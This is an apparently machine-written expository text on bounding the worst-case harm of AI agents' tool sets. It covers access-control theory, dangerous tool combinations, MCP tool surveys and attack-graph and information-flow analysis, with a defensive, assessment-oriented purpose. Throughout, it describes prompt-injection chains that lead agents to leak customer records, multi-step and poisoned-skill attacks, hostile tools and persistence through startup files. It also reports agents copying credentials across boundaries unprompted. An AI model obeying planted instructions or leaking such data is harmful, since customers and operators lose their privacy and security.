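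An agent's refusals should lower the estimate of expected loss but not the worst-case estimate. The worst-case estimate can count limits that a wrapper around the tool enforces, and *A Capability-Based Module System for Authority Control* (2017) defines authority in a way that allows this. If a company wants the worst-case estimate to reflect a rule against emailing strangers, it can put the rule in the mail server's code.

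### What is undecidable

A bound is useful only if someone can calculate it. In *On Protection in Operating Systems* (conference paper 1975, journal version 1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked whether that is always possible.

An access matrix represents a system as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object, such as "read" or "own". A fixed set of commands can change the table. For example, one command might check that Sam owns a file and then give Joe the right to read it. The safety problem is whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right in a cell that did not have it before. This counts as a leak even if the right appears only briefly.

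Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can solve this problem for every system. They showed how to build an access matrix that imitates any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The subjects represent the cells of the tape, the rights record the machine's symbols and current state, and each command carries out one step. One right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Since no algorithm can predict whether every Turing machine will reach that state, none can decide safety for all access matrices.

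The proof depends on commands that can keep creating new subjects. If the set of subjects and objects is fixed, the number of possible tables is finite, and a computer could in principle check them all. The problem is also decidable if each command makes only one elementary change, but Harrison and colleagues admit that such systems are "not terribly realistic". Even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes.

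Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* later corrected a proof about these simpler systems. The original proof that the problem belongs to the complexity class NP ignored commands that delete rights, but deleting a right and then restoring it counts as a leak under the original paper's definition. The error does not affect the undecidability result for general systems.

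Harrison and colleagues pointed out that researchers could still study restricted classes of systems or individual cases. They warned against reading their result as showing that nobody can establish the safety of any real system, but people often misread it that way. Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control* (2005), call a version of this misreading a "myth". They give an algorithm for checking safety in an early and influential scheme where owners decide who may use their files. Its running time grows with the cube of the input's size, which is manageable for many systems.

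Li and Tripunitara also correct the original advice on trusted subjects. Harrison and colleagues suggested deleting these subjects from the matrix before the test, because their power to give away rights would make almost everything look unsafe. Li and Tripunitara instead keep them in the model and only prevent them from initiating changes, because a trusted subject that would never start a leak can still act as an intermediary in one. If someone deleted the support agent from the graph because the company trusts it, the analysis would miss the ways others could use it as a confused deputy.

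### A small take-grant example

The take-grant model is a restricted system for which the safety problem can be solved quickly. Jones, Lipton and Snyder warn in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* (1976) that simple protection rules can interact in extremely complex ways. In *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* (1988), Bishop sets out the model's rules and proves when a right can spread.

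The model is a graph of active subjects and passive objects, with arrows for rights. A subject with "take" over something can copy any right that thing holds. A subject with "grant" over something can give it any right the subject has. Subjects can also create new objects and give up rights. A passive object can hold a right, much as a file can contain a password.

Suppose the support agent can place files in a shared folder, and a report program collects them. The report program can also read the payroll database. In the model, the agent has "grant" over the folder, and the program has "take" over the folder and "read" over payroll. Files seem to travel only from the agent to the program, but access to payroll can travel the other way:

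| Step | Who acts | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | Create | The agent has "take" and "grant" over a new file |
| 2 | Agent | Grant | The folder holds "grant" over the new file |
| 3 | Report program | Take | The program has "grant" over the new file |
| 4 | Report program | Grant | The new file holds "read" over payroll |
| 5 | Agent | Take | The agent has "read" over payroll |

Bishop's theorem gives the same answer without anyone having to find the five steps. It requires that some party already hold the right, as the report program does, and that a chain of subjects link that party to the one seeking the right. The path between each pair of neighbours in the chain must match one of a few patterns. One pattern is a path of "take" arrows that all point the same way. Another is a path with a single "grant" arrow in either direction, where any "take" arrows on either side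 of it point inwards from the two subjects. The path through the shared folder fits the second pattern. If both the agent and the program could only take from the folder, the path would fit neither pattern, and the right could not be passed this way.

An algorithm can check these conditions in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though subjects may create any number of new objects. This makes the model attractive for larger systems. Later graph methods for agents deal with similar questions about reachability.

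The answer for payroll is still only "maybe", because steps 3 and 4 depend on what the report program does. If its code only adds up figures from the files, a partially behavioural bound can rule out the leak. If the report program is itself an AI agent that reads the files as text, a planted instruction might be enough to make it do what those steps require.

Bishop uses separate rules for information because it can spread even when access rights do not. One rule covers a subject that can read from one place and write to another, and so can pass information between them. For example, the support agent could read a customer's record and use send_email to send it to a stranger. A check of rights alone would miss this leak, because the stranger never gains access to the customer database.

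## How harm grows when tools are combined

Leaking a customer's record by email takes two tools, one to read the record and one to send it. An assessor who looked at send_email on its own would see a tool that can send strangers unwanted email. The harm it could do to the company's customers depends on the agent's other tools, so the estimate has to cover whole sets of tools.

### The marginal worst case

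Let W(S) be the worst case for a set of tools S, meaning the greatest harm an agent could do with them under the estimate's stated assumptions. The marginal worst case of a new tool t is what it adds to that figure:

marginal worst case of t = W(S with t) − W(S)

A simple measure of harm for the support agent is the number of customer records a stranger could obtain before staff next review the logs. This leaves out fraud, lost trust and legal costs, which need separate measures. The agent has time to look up all 40,000 records and could send them in 40 emails of 1,000 records each.

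| Tools already held | W without send_email | W with send_email | Marginal worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| read_ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lookup_customer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| read_ticket, lookup_customer, save_draft | 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| The same three and an unrestricted shell | 40,000 | 40,000 | 0 |

An agent with only send_email can still send spam or fraudulent messages from the company's address, a small harm that the table doesn't count. Tickets may also contain personal details, which an agent with both read_ticket and send_email could leak.

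The third row is zero only because the estimate assumes an outsider who attacks by writing tickets, and this agent never reads tickets. A malicious employee or a backdoor in the model would not need tickets, and could leak all 40,000 records using just lookup_customer and send_email.

The fourth row assumes the reviewer will reject any draft that contains someone else's record. If the reviewer approves everything, the agent can already leak the whole database through save_draft, which has no stated size limit, and send_email appears to add nothing. A low marginal figure can mean that the existing tools were already dangerous, so the assessor should always report W(S) next to it.

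Adding a tool can't lower W(S), because an attacker who controls the agent can leave the new tool unused. The marginal worst cases add up to the same total in any order, but the order determines each tool's share. If the company adds read_ticket, lookup_customer and send_email in that order, their marginal worst cases are 0, 0 and 40,000. If it adds lookup_customer last, the figure for lookup_customer is 40,000 and the figure for send_email is 0. An approval of send_email made before the agent could read customer records is no longer valid once it can.

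### Harm greater than the sum of its parts

Harm is superadditive when two sets of tools can do more together than the sum of what each can do alone:

W(S and T together) > W(S) + W(T)

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formally models how combining tools can create harm. It represents a system as a collection of items and rules, where each rule makes a new item available once the agent has all the items the rule requires. The smallest dangerous example has two harmless items, u₁ and u₂, and one rule that produces a forbidden outcome, f, when the agent has both. An agent with only one of the items can't reach f.

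Spera calls a set of tools minimal unsafe if it can reach a forbidden outcome but no longer could if any one tool were removed. For the support agent, read_ticket, lookup_customer and send_email form such a set. Every pair of these tools scores zero under the estimate's assumptions, so an assessor who tested the tools singly or in pairs would miss the danger. Spera also proves that every subset of a safe set is safe. Once the assessor has a list of the minimal unsafe sets, which takes an algorithm to compile in a large system, they only need to check whether a new tool completes one of them.

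The basic problem predates AI agents. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) points out that McCullough showed that connecting two secure systems can produce an insecure one. The structure needed for this problem is also common in practice. Spera found that 42.6% of 900 multi-tool tasks from two public collections included a step that needed several earlier results at once. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure measures how often tools depend on each other jointly, not how often they do harm.

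One of Spera's theorems states that the gain from each added item shrinks as the set grows. This would mislead an assessor, because the paper's own example contradicts it. Adding u₂ to an empty set makes only u₂ available, but adding it to a set that contains u₁ makes both u₂ and f available.

### When another tool adds almost nothing

Harm can also saturate, so that new tools stop raising the worst case because the agent could already do everything they offer. This usually happens because the agent has an unrestricted shell. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for running commands that can fetch a web page written by an attacker, read a local file containing keys and upload the file elsewhere. An agent with this tool gains little from a separate web fetcher, file reader or mail sender.

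In the last row of the support agent's table, the shell runs on the MCP server's machine and has internet access. The agent can therefore use the stored database credential to leak every record without send_email.

Even when an agent already has a shell, a new tool matters if it gives the agent access to something the shell could not reach. With send_email, the agent could write from the company's mail account, which customers are more likely to trust than an unknown address. A payment tool on a separate server would raise the worst case by the amount its account can pay.

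A marginal worst case of zero doesn't make a tool safe to keep. Suppose the agent can leak 40,000 records through either the shell or send_email. Removing only one tool wouldn't reduce the number of records the agent could leak, so each tool has a marginal worst case of zero when the assessor considers it separately. The company has to remove both to bring that number down to zero.

A shell also makes an agent's behaviour impossible to predict in general, for much the same reason that Harrison and colleagues' safety problem is undecidable. Franco and Gershenson prove this with an agent that runs a dangerous program only if a harmless one ever finishes. Limits on memory and running time make the prediction possible in principle, but still too hard to be practical.

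A worst-case estimate avoids this difficulty by assuming that the agent runs the dangerous program and counting only the limits that the shell's environment enforces.

### Combinations to look for

The best-known dangerous combination is Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025). An attacker can use instructions in the untrusted content to make the agent send the private data out.

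Willison blames MCP for encouraging people to mix tools from different sources, which can unintentionally give an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. A single server may provide all three. GitHub's official MCP server could read private code repositories, read public issues, which anyone can file, and publish proposed changes to code. An attacker could therefore file an issue that led an agent to copy private material into a public proposal.

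Outbound channels are easy to overlook. Willison notes that a tool can carry stolen data out by requesting a web address, loading an image or showing the user a link to click. The assessor should count a tool as outbound if an outsider can observe any part of what it requests.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Within one session, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. The last property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers an agent that reads strangers' messages and can delete customer records, even if it can't send anything.

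Meta gives the example of an email assistant much like the support agent. Meta suggests that such an agent may read both untrusted messages and private mail if a person checks each draft or the agent can write only to trusted recipients. The support agent meets this condition with save_draft but not with send_email.

Meta warns that its rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. A coding agent that reads only trusted text satisfies the rule, but it still needs a worst-case estimate if it can change production systems, because it could destroy them by accident.

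Checking permissions tool by tool doesn't catch these combinations. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls it "permission laundering" when an agent passes every check and still causes an unsafe result. In the paper's example, the agent reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary to an outside address.

A tool that writes files is dangerous in combination with anything that runs those files. Many computers run certain files automatically, such as the start-up file that a shell reads each time someone opens it. Zhao and colleagues describe how text planted in a chat channel could lead an agent to change such a file. The agent would have used only a chat reader and a file writer, but the attacker could then run commands. Those commands could keep running after the agent's session ended, so a time limit on the agent would not contain the harm.

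Harm also grows when an agent can both request an action and approve it. Companies often divide a risky action between two people so that neither can complete it alone. An agent that can only request payments can at worst create many requests for someone to reject, and one that can only approve payments depends on other people to request them. An agent with both tools can pay anyone, up to the limit of the account, without anyone else's approval.

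A tool that can read a secret becomes more dangerous when the agent can also reach a service that accepts it. If a file reader can open a configuration file containing a key, and a web tool can contact the service that issued the key, the agent can do whatever the key permits, even though neither tool's name or description would indicate this.

Secrets can also spread without an attacker. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks in workspaces that contained fake credentials, then searched the agents' tool calls for those credentials. They ran five models on 147 tasks, for 3,615 runs in total. Some tasks asked only for something like a summary, report or script, so the agent could have left the credentials out. In the risky versions of these tasks, credentials crossed a boundary at rates of 11.5% to 41.3%, depending on the model. A copied key may end up in a document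 that many more people and programs can read.

### The census of MCP tools

Zhao and colleagues measured how common the parts of the lethal trifecta are among 12,230 public tools from 1,360 MCP servers. They used a language model to flag tools that, based on their descriptions, might take in outside text, read private data or send data out, and three human reviewers checked the results. The researchers then tried the tools in a real AI application, using planted text and fake secrets where possible.

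| Group | Number of tools |
|---|---|
| Collected | 12,230 |
| Flagged from their descriptions | 5,666 |
| Confirmed by running them | 1,062 |
| Confirmed to take in outside text | 487 |
| Confirmed to read private data | 406 |
| Confirmed to send data out | 190 |
| Confirmed to do all three | 2 |

An attacker who wants to steal data needs one tool for each of the three roles. The number of ways to choose them is:

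487 × 406 × 190 = 37,567,180

About 7,400 of these choices use the same tool in more than one role, too few to change the total much. Someone who reviewed each tool separately would find only two that could carry out the whole theft.

The number of confirmed tools is probably too low. About 30% of the servers needed account tokens that were hard to obtain, for example because the service asked for a credit card. Others depended on complex software or failed to run reliably. An assessor therefore shouldn't treat the remaining 4,604 flagged tools as harmless.

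To test whether such combinations work in practice, Zhao and colleagues built ten chains from popular tools. They paired tools from different servers at random for nine chains and took all three tools from one server for the tenth. They ran each chain ten times in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, which they set to act without asking for confirmation. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 trials succeeded.

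The chain that failed all ten times combined a web scraper, a reader for work plans and a tool for naming folders in a music collection. Zhao and colleagues think the tools had too little in common for the model to use them together naturally. Their explanation seems plausible, but ten failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26% at 95% confidence. The worst-case estimate also assumes an attacker with full control of the agent, who would not need the combination to seem natural.

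Results also differed greatly between models. The researchers tested one chain of a web fetcher, a file reader and a mail sender with three styles of planted text in five applications. The chain failed in all 75 trials on GPT-5 and all 75 on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. It succeeded in 53 of 75 trials on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 45 of 60 on DeepSeek R1.

The leak rate also depended on the application. GPT-4.1 leaked data in 9 of 15 trials in one application, but in only 3 of 60 across the other four. Newer models have replaced all the models tested, and these differences in leak rate affect the expected loss but not the worst case.

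### Steps that look harmless one at a time

Some sequences of tool calls do harm without moving data anywhere. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to compress an important document into an archive, then to delete the original because the archive contains a copy, and later to delete all archives to free up space. Together these requests destroy the document, though each one sounds like routine housekeeping.

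This sequence doesn't raise W(S), because an agent that can delete files could have deleted the document at the start. The sequence matters when the estimate includes a safeguard that checks one call at a time. A reviewer who would never approve deleting the only copy might approve each of these requests. A file server that kept deleted files for a month would prevent the loss regardless of the sequence.

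STAC presents 483 sequences of two to six tool calls in which every call except the last was harmless by itself. Agents based on eight models carried out the harmful final call within three attempts in an average of 91.2% of cases. The attacker's individual requests rarely looked harmful, and the agents rarely refused them.

However, the earlier steps were often unnecessary. In 390 of the cases, a single request for the final action worked 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full sequence. The attacker also knew the tools and the stored data in advance. On real MCP servers, where the attacker had to discover the data, the success rate was 35.5%.

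Reviewing the whole conversation gave only limited protection. The researchers told GPT-4.1 to weigh the possible harms and benefits of each call in light of the conversation so far. This cut the attacker's success rate on the first attempt from 87.4% to 58.6%, but by the third attempt the rate was back up to 86.7%.

Harm can also be spread across an agent's skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and reference material that it loads for particular tasks. In *Stealth Apart, Harm Together*, Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe three altered skills that together analyse a company's earnings call. The first moves warnings about the company's survival into a separate field, the second gives that field little weight, and the third leaves low-weight material out of the final memo. Each change has a respectable justification, but the memo recommends buying or holding the shares without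 mentioning that the company is running out of money.

Zhu and colleagues tested 213 such cases on three agent systems with eight models. The average success rate was 89.4%, with model averages ranging from 76.5% to 97.1%. Scanners that checked skills individually passed more than 86% of the altered ones, at most five percentage points below their pass rates for the originals. Scanners that checked all the skills in a case together still passed more than 80% of the altered sets.

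In cases with three altered skills, undoing one change reduced the success rate to between 13% and 18%, which is strong evidence that the harm came from the combination. The 89.4% figure is less informative because the researchers had kept only cases that worked during development. They describe their attack rates as a stress test, not a forecast, and don't know how often a real agent ends up with several skills from the same attacker.

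A hostile tool can exploit other tools even if it has no access to their systems. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2026) examines agents that choose from a shared pool of tools. The researchers tested 66 real tools from LangChain and Llama-Index, two frameworks for building agents. For each one, their program created a hostile tool presented as helping with the real tool's work, for instance by preparing its input or checking its output.

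Agents inserted the hostile tool into tasks involving 50 of the 66 real tools (75%) in at least one of five rounds. The hostile tool collected data connected with 48 of the real tools (72%) and corrupted the inputs or results of 45 (68%). In one run, it changed a request for Netflix's share price into one for Nike's.

These tests used GPT-4o, an old model, and assumed that a hostile tool was already in the pool. The researchers also left out tools that required paid accounts or were difficult to set up. Still, the result affects how an assessor should classify any tool run by another company. Suppose the support agent gained an outside service that checks the format of postal addresses. The service would have no credential for the customer database, but the agent could pass it whatever lookup_customer had returned. The service's marginal worst case would include those records, even though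 its inventory entry lists only an address checker.

### Does counting combinations exaggerate the risk?

Nearly all of the 37.6 million combinations are hypothetical, because no agent has tools from all 1,360 servers. Many of the combinations that do exist would fail. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) scanned 15,452 repositories of MCP server code for paths along which data could reach a dangerous operation. The final review confirmed 118 paths across 87 servers and rejected 431 other candidates. Counting every candidate as a vulnerability would have overstated the total more than fourfold.

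Some combinations are also far more likely to cause harm than others, but a simple count would give them all equal weight. In the MCPHunt tests, Li and colleagues sorted tasks into nine types of pathway by where the data came from and where it could go. GPT-5.4's rate of spreading credentials unnecessarily ranged from 0% for some types to 74.4% for another. By one statistical measure, the type of pathway explained about twice as much of the variation as the choice of model did.

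The number of combinations is a poor measure of risk. It is also a poor measure of the worst case, because different combinations can cause the same harm. If an agent has ten ways to leak the same 40,000 customer records, the worst case is still a leak of 40,000 records. The census figure does show, however, that reviewing tools individually will miss almost every dangerous combination.

The calculation for a particular agent is much smaller. If the agent has *a* tools that take in outside text and *b* that read private data, adding one outbound tool creates *a* × *b* combinations. The support agent has one of each, so adding send_email creates one combination, which the assessor can examine directly without relying on averages from other people's tools.

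The number of routes does matter when the company wants to close them, because removing one outbound tool achieves little if another can reach the same destination, as in the example of the shell and send_email.

A low success rate doesn't lower the worst case, for the same reason that a model's refusals don't. Willison calls stopping 99% of attacks a failing grade in application security. He recommends removing one part of the trifecta and considers the outbound channel generally the easiest. For the support agent, rejecting send_email would keep the figure at zero only as long as the reviewer catches bad drafts and no other tool can send records out.

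## Tracing paths through tools, data and other agents

Adding send_email to the support agent creates one dangerous combination, which an assessor can find by reading a short list of tools. An agent with 60 tools on a dozen servers has too many combinations to find by reading, so the assessor has to calculate them.

The usual method is to describe each tool by what it needs and what it produces. The assessor lists the conditions an outsider can create alone, applies every tool whose needs are on the list, and adds the results to the list. The assessor repeats this until a round adds nothing new, at which point the list contains everything reachable.

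The support agent's tools have these entries:

| Tool | Needs | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| read_ticket | A stranger's text in a ticket | The stranger directs the agent |
| lookup_customer | The stranger directs the agent | The agent holds customer records |
| save_draft | The stranger directs the agent | A draft containing anything the agent holds |
| send_email | The stranger directs the agent | An email to anyone, containing anything the agent holds |

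The first entry treats every prompt injection as successful, because the estimate doesn't count the model's own resistance. The calculation then takes four rounds:

| Round | New facts with the existing tools | Extra facts with send_email |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A stranger's text is in a ticket | None |
| 1 | The stranger directs the agent | None |
| 2 | The agent holds customer records; a draft contains the stranger's text | Anyone can receive the stranger's text from the company's address |
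| 3 | A draft contains customer records | The stranger has customer records |
| 4 | None | None |

Without send_email, the records get only as far as a draft, because the estimate relies on the reviewer to reject it. To see what happens if the reviewer approves everything, the assessor adds the reviewer as another entry, which needs a draft and produces an email to whomever the draft names. The stranger then gets the records in round 4, even without send_email.

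The calculation shows whether records can get out, but not how many; the figure of 40,000 comes from the limits in the inventory. Repeated actions need a separate check. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) looks for loops in which an agent can keep taking costly or state-changing actions without an effective limit, and reports that earlier analysis tools for agents did not specifically check for them.

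### Why the calculation stays cheap

Every round except the last adds at least one fact, so a system with 30 possible facts needs at most 31 rounds. If each fact could be true or false, the system would have more than a billion possible states. The method doesn't have to go through them, because facts are never removed from the list and the order of the steps makes no difference.

By the same reasoning, a single run with all of an agent's tools covers everything that any smaller set could reach, because the agent can leave tools unused. Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, argues that securing an agent means considering every possible combination of its tools, and 20 tools have about a million. The assessor doesn't have to run each combination separately, and needs further runs only to find out which tools are responsible for a result.

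This shortcut depends on monotonicity, the assumption that nothing an attacker does prevents him from doing anything else he could do. Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik show in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* that this assumption reduces the time the analysis takes from exponential to polynomial. At worst, their algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the number of possible attack steps times the square of the number of facts.

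Some attacks break the assumption. In one example from Ammann and his co-authors, an intruder relays traffic through an intermediate machine, which occupies a network port that another attack might need. They ignore the conflict because a clever attacker could switch the port between the two uses. They also ignore the possibility that someone catches the attacker partway through.

Agents have similar limits, such as budgets and single-use approvals. Suppose an agent has one approval code that could release either of two payments. The calculation lists both as reachable, so adding them together would overstate the harm, which is safer than understating it when estimating an upper bound.

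An action that depends on something being absent can cause the opposite error, in which the assessor misses a real path. For example, a transfer might go through only when the fraud monitor is not running. The method doesn't allow "not" in a step's requirements, so an assessor might leave the transfer out. It is better to treat "the monitor is off" as a separate fact, and to include it among the starting facts if the monitor might already be down.

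### Attack graphs

The method comes from network security, where intruders often have to exploit several flaws in a row to reach their target. An attack graph shows every sequence of steps that would get them there. In 2002, Sheyner and colleagues generated these graphs with a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach.

In their paper, reprinted in Longstaff and Wing's *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (2004), they first analysed an example with two target machines and four kinds of attack step, which took about five seconds. They then added two machines, four more attack steps and more vulnerabilities. The new graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges, and took two hours to build. Ammann and colleagues calculated that their own method would need at most 229 nodes, one for each fact, for the same problem.

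Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005), in *MulVAL*, wrote the facts and steps in Datalog, a simple logic language. A Datalog rule for the support agent might look like this:

has(stranger, Record) :- directs(stranger, agent), holds(agent, Record), canEmail(agent, stranger).

The part before ":-" is true if everything after it is true. "Record" has a capital letter because it is a variable, so the rule covers every record.

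MulVAL takes the known vulnerabilities, the configuration of each machine, the firewall settings, the users, and the policy on who may access what. It also needs rules for how these interact. On an ordinary PC of the time, it analysed a simulated network of 2,000 machines in about 16 seconds.

Ou and his co-authors also tried it on part of a real network with about 700 users. The workstations had four known vulnerabilities, but only one, in an image library, gave an outsider a way in. Exploiting the other three required an account on the machine, which only trusted people had. The administrators fixed the image library and could leave the rest alone, which avoided restarting machines that people were using.

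MulVAL can also test the effects of flaws that nobody has discovered, which is especially useful for a worst-case estimate. An assessor could suppose that one MCP server has a flaw that exposes its credential, then see what else becomes reachable. For a network of 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of program, MulVAL took 12 seconds to try each hypothetical flaw on its own and 273 seconds to try every pair.

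However, the 2005 version could not analyse vulnerabilities that only leaked or altered information, and leaks are the main concern with the support agent. Someone also has to supply the facts and rules. *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) notes that experts have traditionally written the rules by hand.

### Labels that follow information

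Research on leaks had started earlier, with information-flow labels. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) pointed out that most access controls checked each access to a file but not where the information could go next.

Denning's model gives every file, variable and user a security class, and defines how information may flow between classes. Anything calculated from several inputs gets a class that combines theirs. For example, a system might label its data as medical, financial or criminal. A report based on medical and financial records would carry both labels, and could go only to places that accept both.

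The text the support agent's model works from can carry labels in the same way. After a call to lookup_customer, that text is labeled "customer data". A summary or translation of the record keeps the label, because the label depends on the source of the text rather than its wording. A stranger's mailbox isn't cleared to receive customer data, so any email to a stranger after a lookup counts as a possible leak.

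In Denning's model, if every operation respects the labels, every sequence of operations does too. Ordinary permission checks don't guarantee this, so an agent can pass all of them and still leak a confidential document.

Information can also leak without anyone copying it. In Denning's example, a program sets *b* to 0 if *a* is 0. If *b* started with a different value, anyone who sees *b* afterwards can tell whether *a* was 0. Similarly, a stranger's ticket could tell the support agent to send a thank-you message only if a named person is a customer. The message would contain no customer data, but the stranger would learn the answer from whether it arrived. Denning's model covers these implicit flows but leaves out covert channels, such as a program's effect on how busy the system is.

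The drawback is that labels accumulate. Once the support agent has looked up one customer, everything it writes in that session is labelled as customer data, including a reply about opening hours. An assessor who only wants to know what could leak can accept this, but it is a bigger problem for anyone using labels to block calls.

### Toxic flow analysis and other tools

In July 2025, Invariant Labs introduced toxic flow analysis, which builds a graph of the tool sequences an agent could use and labels each tool by how trustworthy its input is, how sensitive its data is, and whether it can send data out. It then looks for sequences that would cause a breach and scores them.

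Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* adds that the scores can reflect the sensitivity of the data, the breadth of access and how easy the attack would be. Ease of attack helps in deciding what to fix first but shouldn't lower a worst-case figure.

Agent Scan, a scanner from Snyk, searches a computer for agents' configuration files, connects to the MCP servers they list, and retrieves the tools' descriptions. In Snyk's examples, it reports toxic flows that could leak data or lead to destructive actions. To get descriptions from a local server, the scanner must run the command in the configuration file that starts it. Scanning an untrusted server can therefore run hostile code, so Snyk recommends using a sandbox. The consultancy Thoughtworks, in *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), called the technique promising but still in its early stages.

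Other methods work from source code or a description of the system. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL with facts about agents, their tools and how they exchange data. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) starts with tools that can perform dangerous operations, such as running a database command, and works backwards to find tools whose outputs fit the next tool's inputs. It then tests the resulting chains. *AgentRaft* (2026) builds a similar graph by analysing the tools' functions and using a language model to check the links. It looks for cases where an agent exposes more data than it should. *Unsafe by Flow* traces data in both directions through the code of MCP servers.

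| Tool | Main input | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Snyk's Agent Scan | Configuration files and tool descriptions | Behaviour that a description omits |
| ATAG, by Gandhi and colleagues | A description of the application and a database of known attacks | Links missing from the description; new attacks |
| *ChainFuzzer* | Source code, descriptions, inputs and outputs | Tools without available code; leaks through an email tool working as intended |
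| *AgentRaft* | The tools' functions | Harm other than exposed data, such as deletion |
| *Unsafe by Flow* | Server code in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript | Servers in other languages, just over a fifth of those collected |

ATAG's database records which attacks have worked against which versions of a model. Someone estimating the worst case doesn't need these records, because they can assume that prompt injection works against every model.

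*Agent Smith in Action* (2026) offers some evidence that tracing paths finds dangers that single-tool checks miss. Its scanner, SCAN-MCP, analysed 100 servers with 754 tools. It reported 20 dangerous tool chains, of which 19 were genuine, and 105 of its 130 reports about individual tools were correct. Three existing scanners could not find the chains because, in the configurations tested, they examined each tool separately. The researchers also ran the last tool in a chain by itself, with the same starting conditions and attacker privileges, and concluded that the harm in the cases they evaluated depended on the chain. The results do not show how many chains SCAN-MCP missed.

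### Several agents

Agents can affect one another by exchanging messages or by using the same storage. Gandhi and colleagues therefore record whether one agent's output reaches another directly, through temporary memory, or through memory that persists between runs. They use a separate kind of fact for agents that share a resource but never communicate directly.

Suppose the invented company doesn't add send_email, but runs a second agent that reads all saved drafts each week and emails staff a list of common questions. The second agent's mail tool accepts any address. A stranger's ticket could make the support agent save a draft that contains customer records and instructions for the second agent. Even if the reviewer rejects the draft, the second agent may read it in the store and email the records to the stranger.

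Both agents would probably pass if assessed separately, because the support agent can't send email and the second agent can't access the customer database. The assessor can find the path by adding entries for the second agent to the needs-and-produces calculation. When the second agent reads a draft containing a stranger's text, the stranger can direct it to email customer data out.

### Parisel's influence graph

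A large company may have many such links between agents. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to identify the ones that span the most distant parts of the organisation. The model arranges the company's systems in a tree, with the whole company at the root, departments on the first level, and smaller units below. The distance between actions on two different systems is:

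d = F × 2^−(2D+1)

D is the depth of the lowest unit that contains both systems, counting the root as 0. F reflects the more sensitive of the two systems and ranges from 1 to 2.

Suppose F is 2. If the two systems share only the company root, D is 0 and the distance is 2 × 1/2 = 1.0. If they are in the same first-level department but different units, D is 1 and the distance is 2 × 1/8 = 0.25.

The next step is to draw an influence graph, with an arrow from one agent to another if the first could have a large enough effect on the second. For this, the first agent must be able to write to something the second reads, or the two must be able to exchange messages. Parisel treats messages as a two-way link, because even a reply to a request can contain injected instructions.

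For agents that share a resource, the strength of the link is the greatest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. For agents that exchange messages, it is the greatest distance between any action of one and any action of the other. The graph includes an arrow only if the link's strength reaches a threshold, θ, that the company chooses. Parisel then includes in an agent's "effective autonomy" every action of every agent it can reach by following the arrows.

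In part of the paper's worked example, an agent requests a release and writes supporting evidence to a queue, and a second agent reads the evidence and decides. The first agent can also write a finance report, and the second can read an engineering policy. Finance and Engineering belong to the same first-level division and F is 1.75, so the link's strength is 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875. This equals the chosen threshold, so the graph includes the link as an arrow. The model then produces a warning that the first agent can influence the decision on its own request, which someone reviewing each agent's permissions could easily miss.

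But the warning depends on permissions that have little to do with the danger. If the second agent lost its access to the engineering policy, the link's strength would fall to about 0.055 and the arrow would disappear, even though the first agent could still put misleading evidence in the queue. A worst-case estimate should therefore set the threshold to zero, so that it includes every way agents can interact.

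The weights are also policy choices, as Parisel acknowledges. Each level of the tree changes the distance by a factor of four, while sensitivity can change it by at most a factor of two, so position in the organisation chart always outweighs sensitivity. Sensitive systems such as payroll and payments could score no more than 0.25 if they belonged to different teams in the same department, while the canteen menu and the meeting-room calendar would score at least 0.5 if they belonged to different departments. A reorganisation could cut a distance to a quarter of its old value without changing what the agents can do.

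Different operations on the same resource have a distance of zero, so the measure does not separate reading one customer's record from deleting the whole customer database, though the deletion is far more harmful. Parisel describes the distance as a measure of structural separation, not severity, and leaves a severity scale to future work. The paper's only example is an invented company. The distances might help an assessor decide which links to examine first, but they are not a good reason to rule any link out.

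### Where the graphs go wrong

A missing link is more dangerous than an unnecessary one because it can make a reachable system look safe, whereas an unnecessary link only takes up some of the assessor's time. Links are also easy to miss: the code scanner that Huang and colleagues tested found nothing in seven vulnerable JavaScript servers because it couldn't analyze JavaScript. If the assessor can't tell whether two things are connected, the graph should include the link until someone shows that it doesn't exist.

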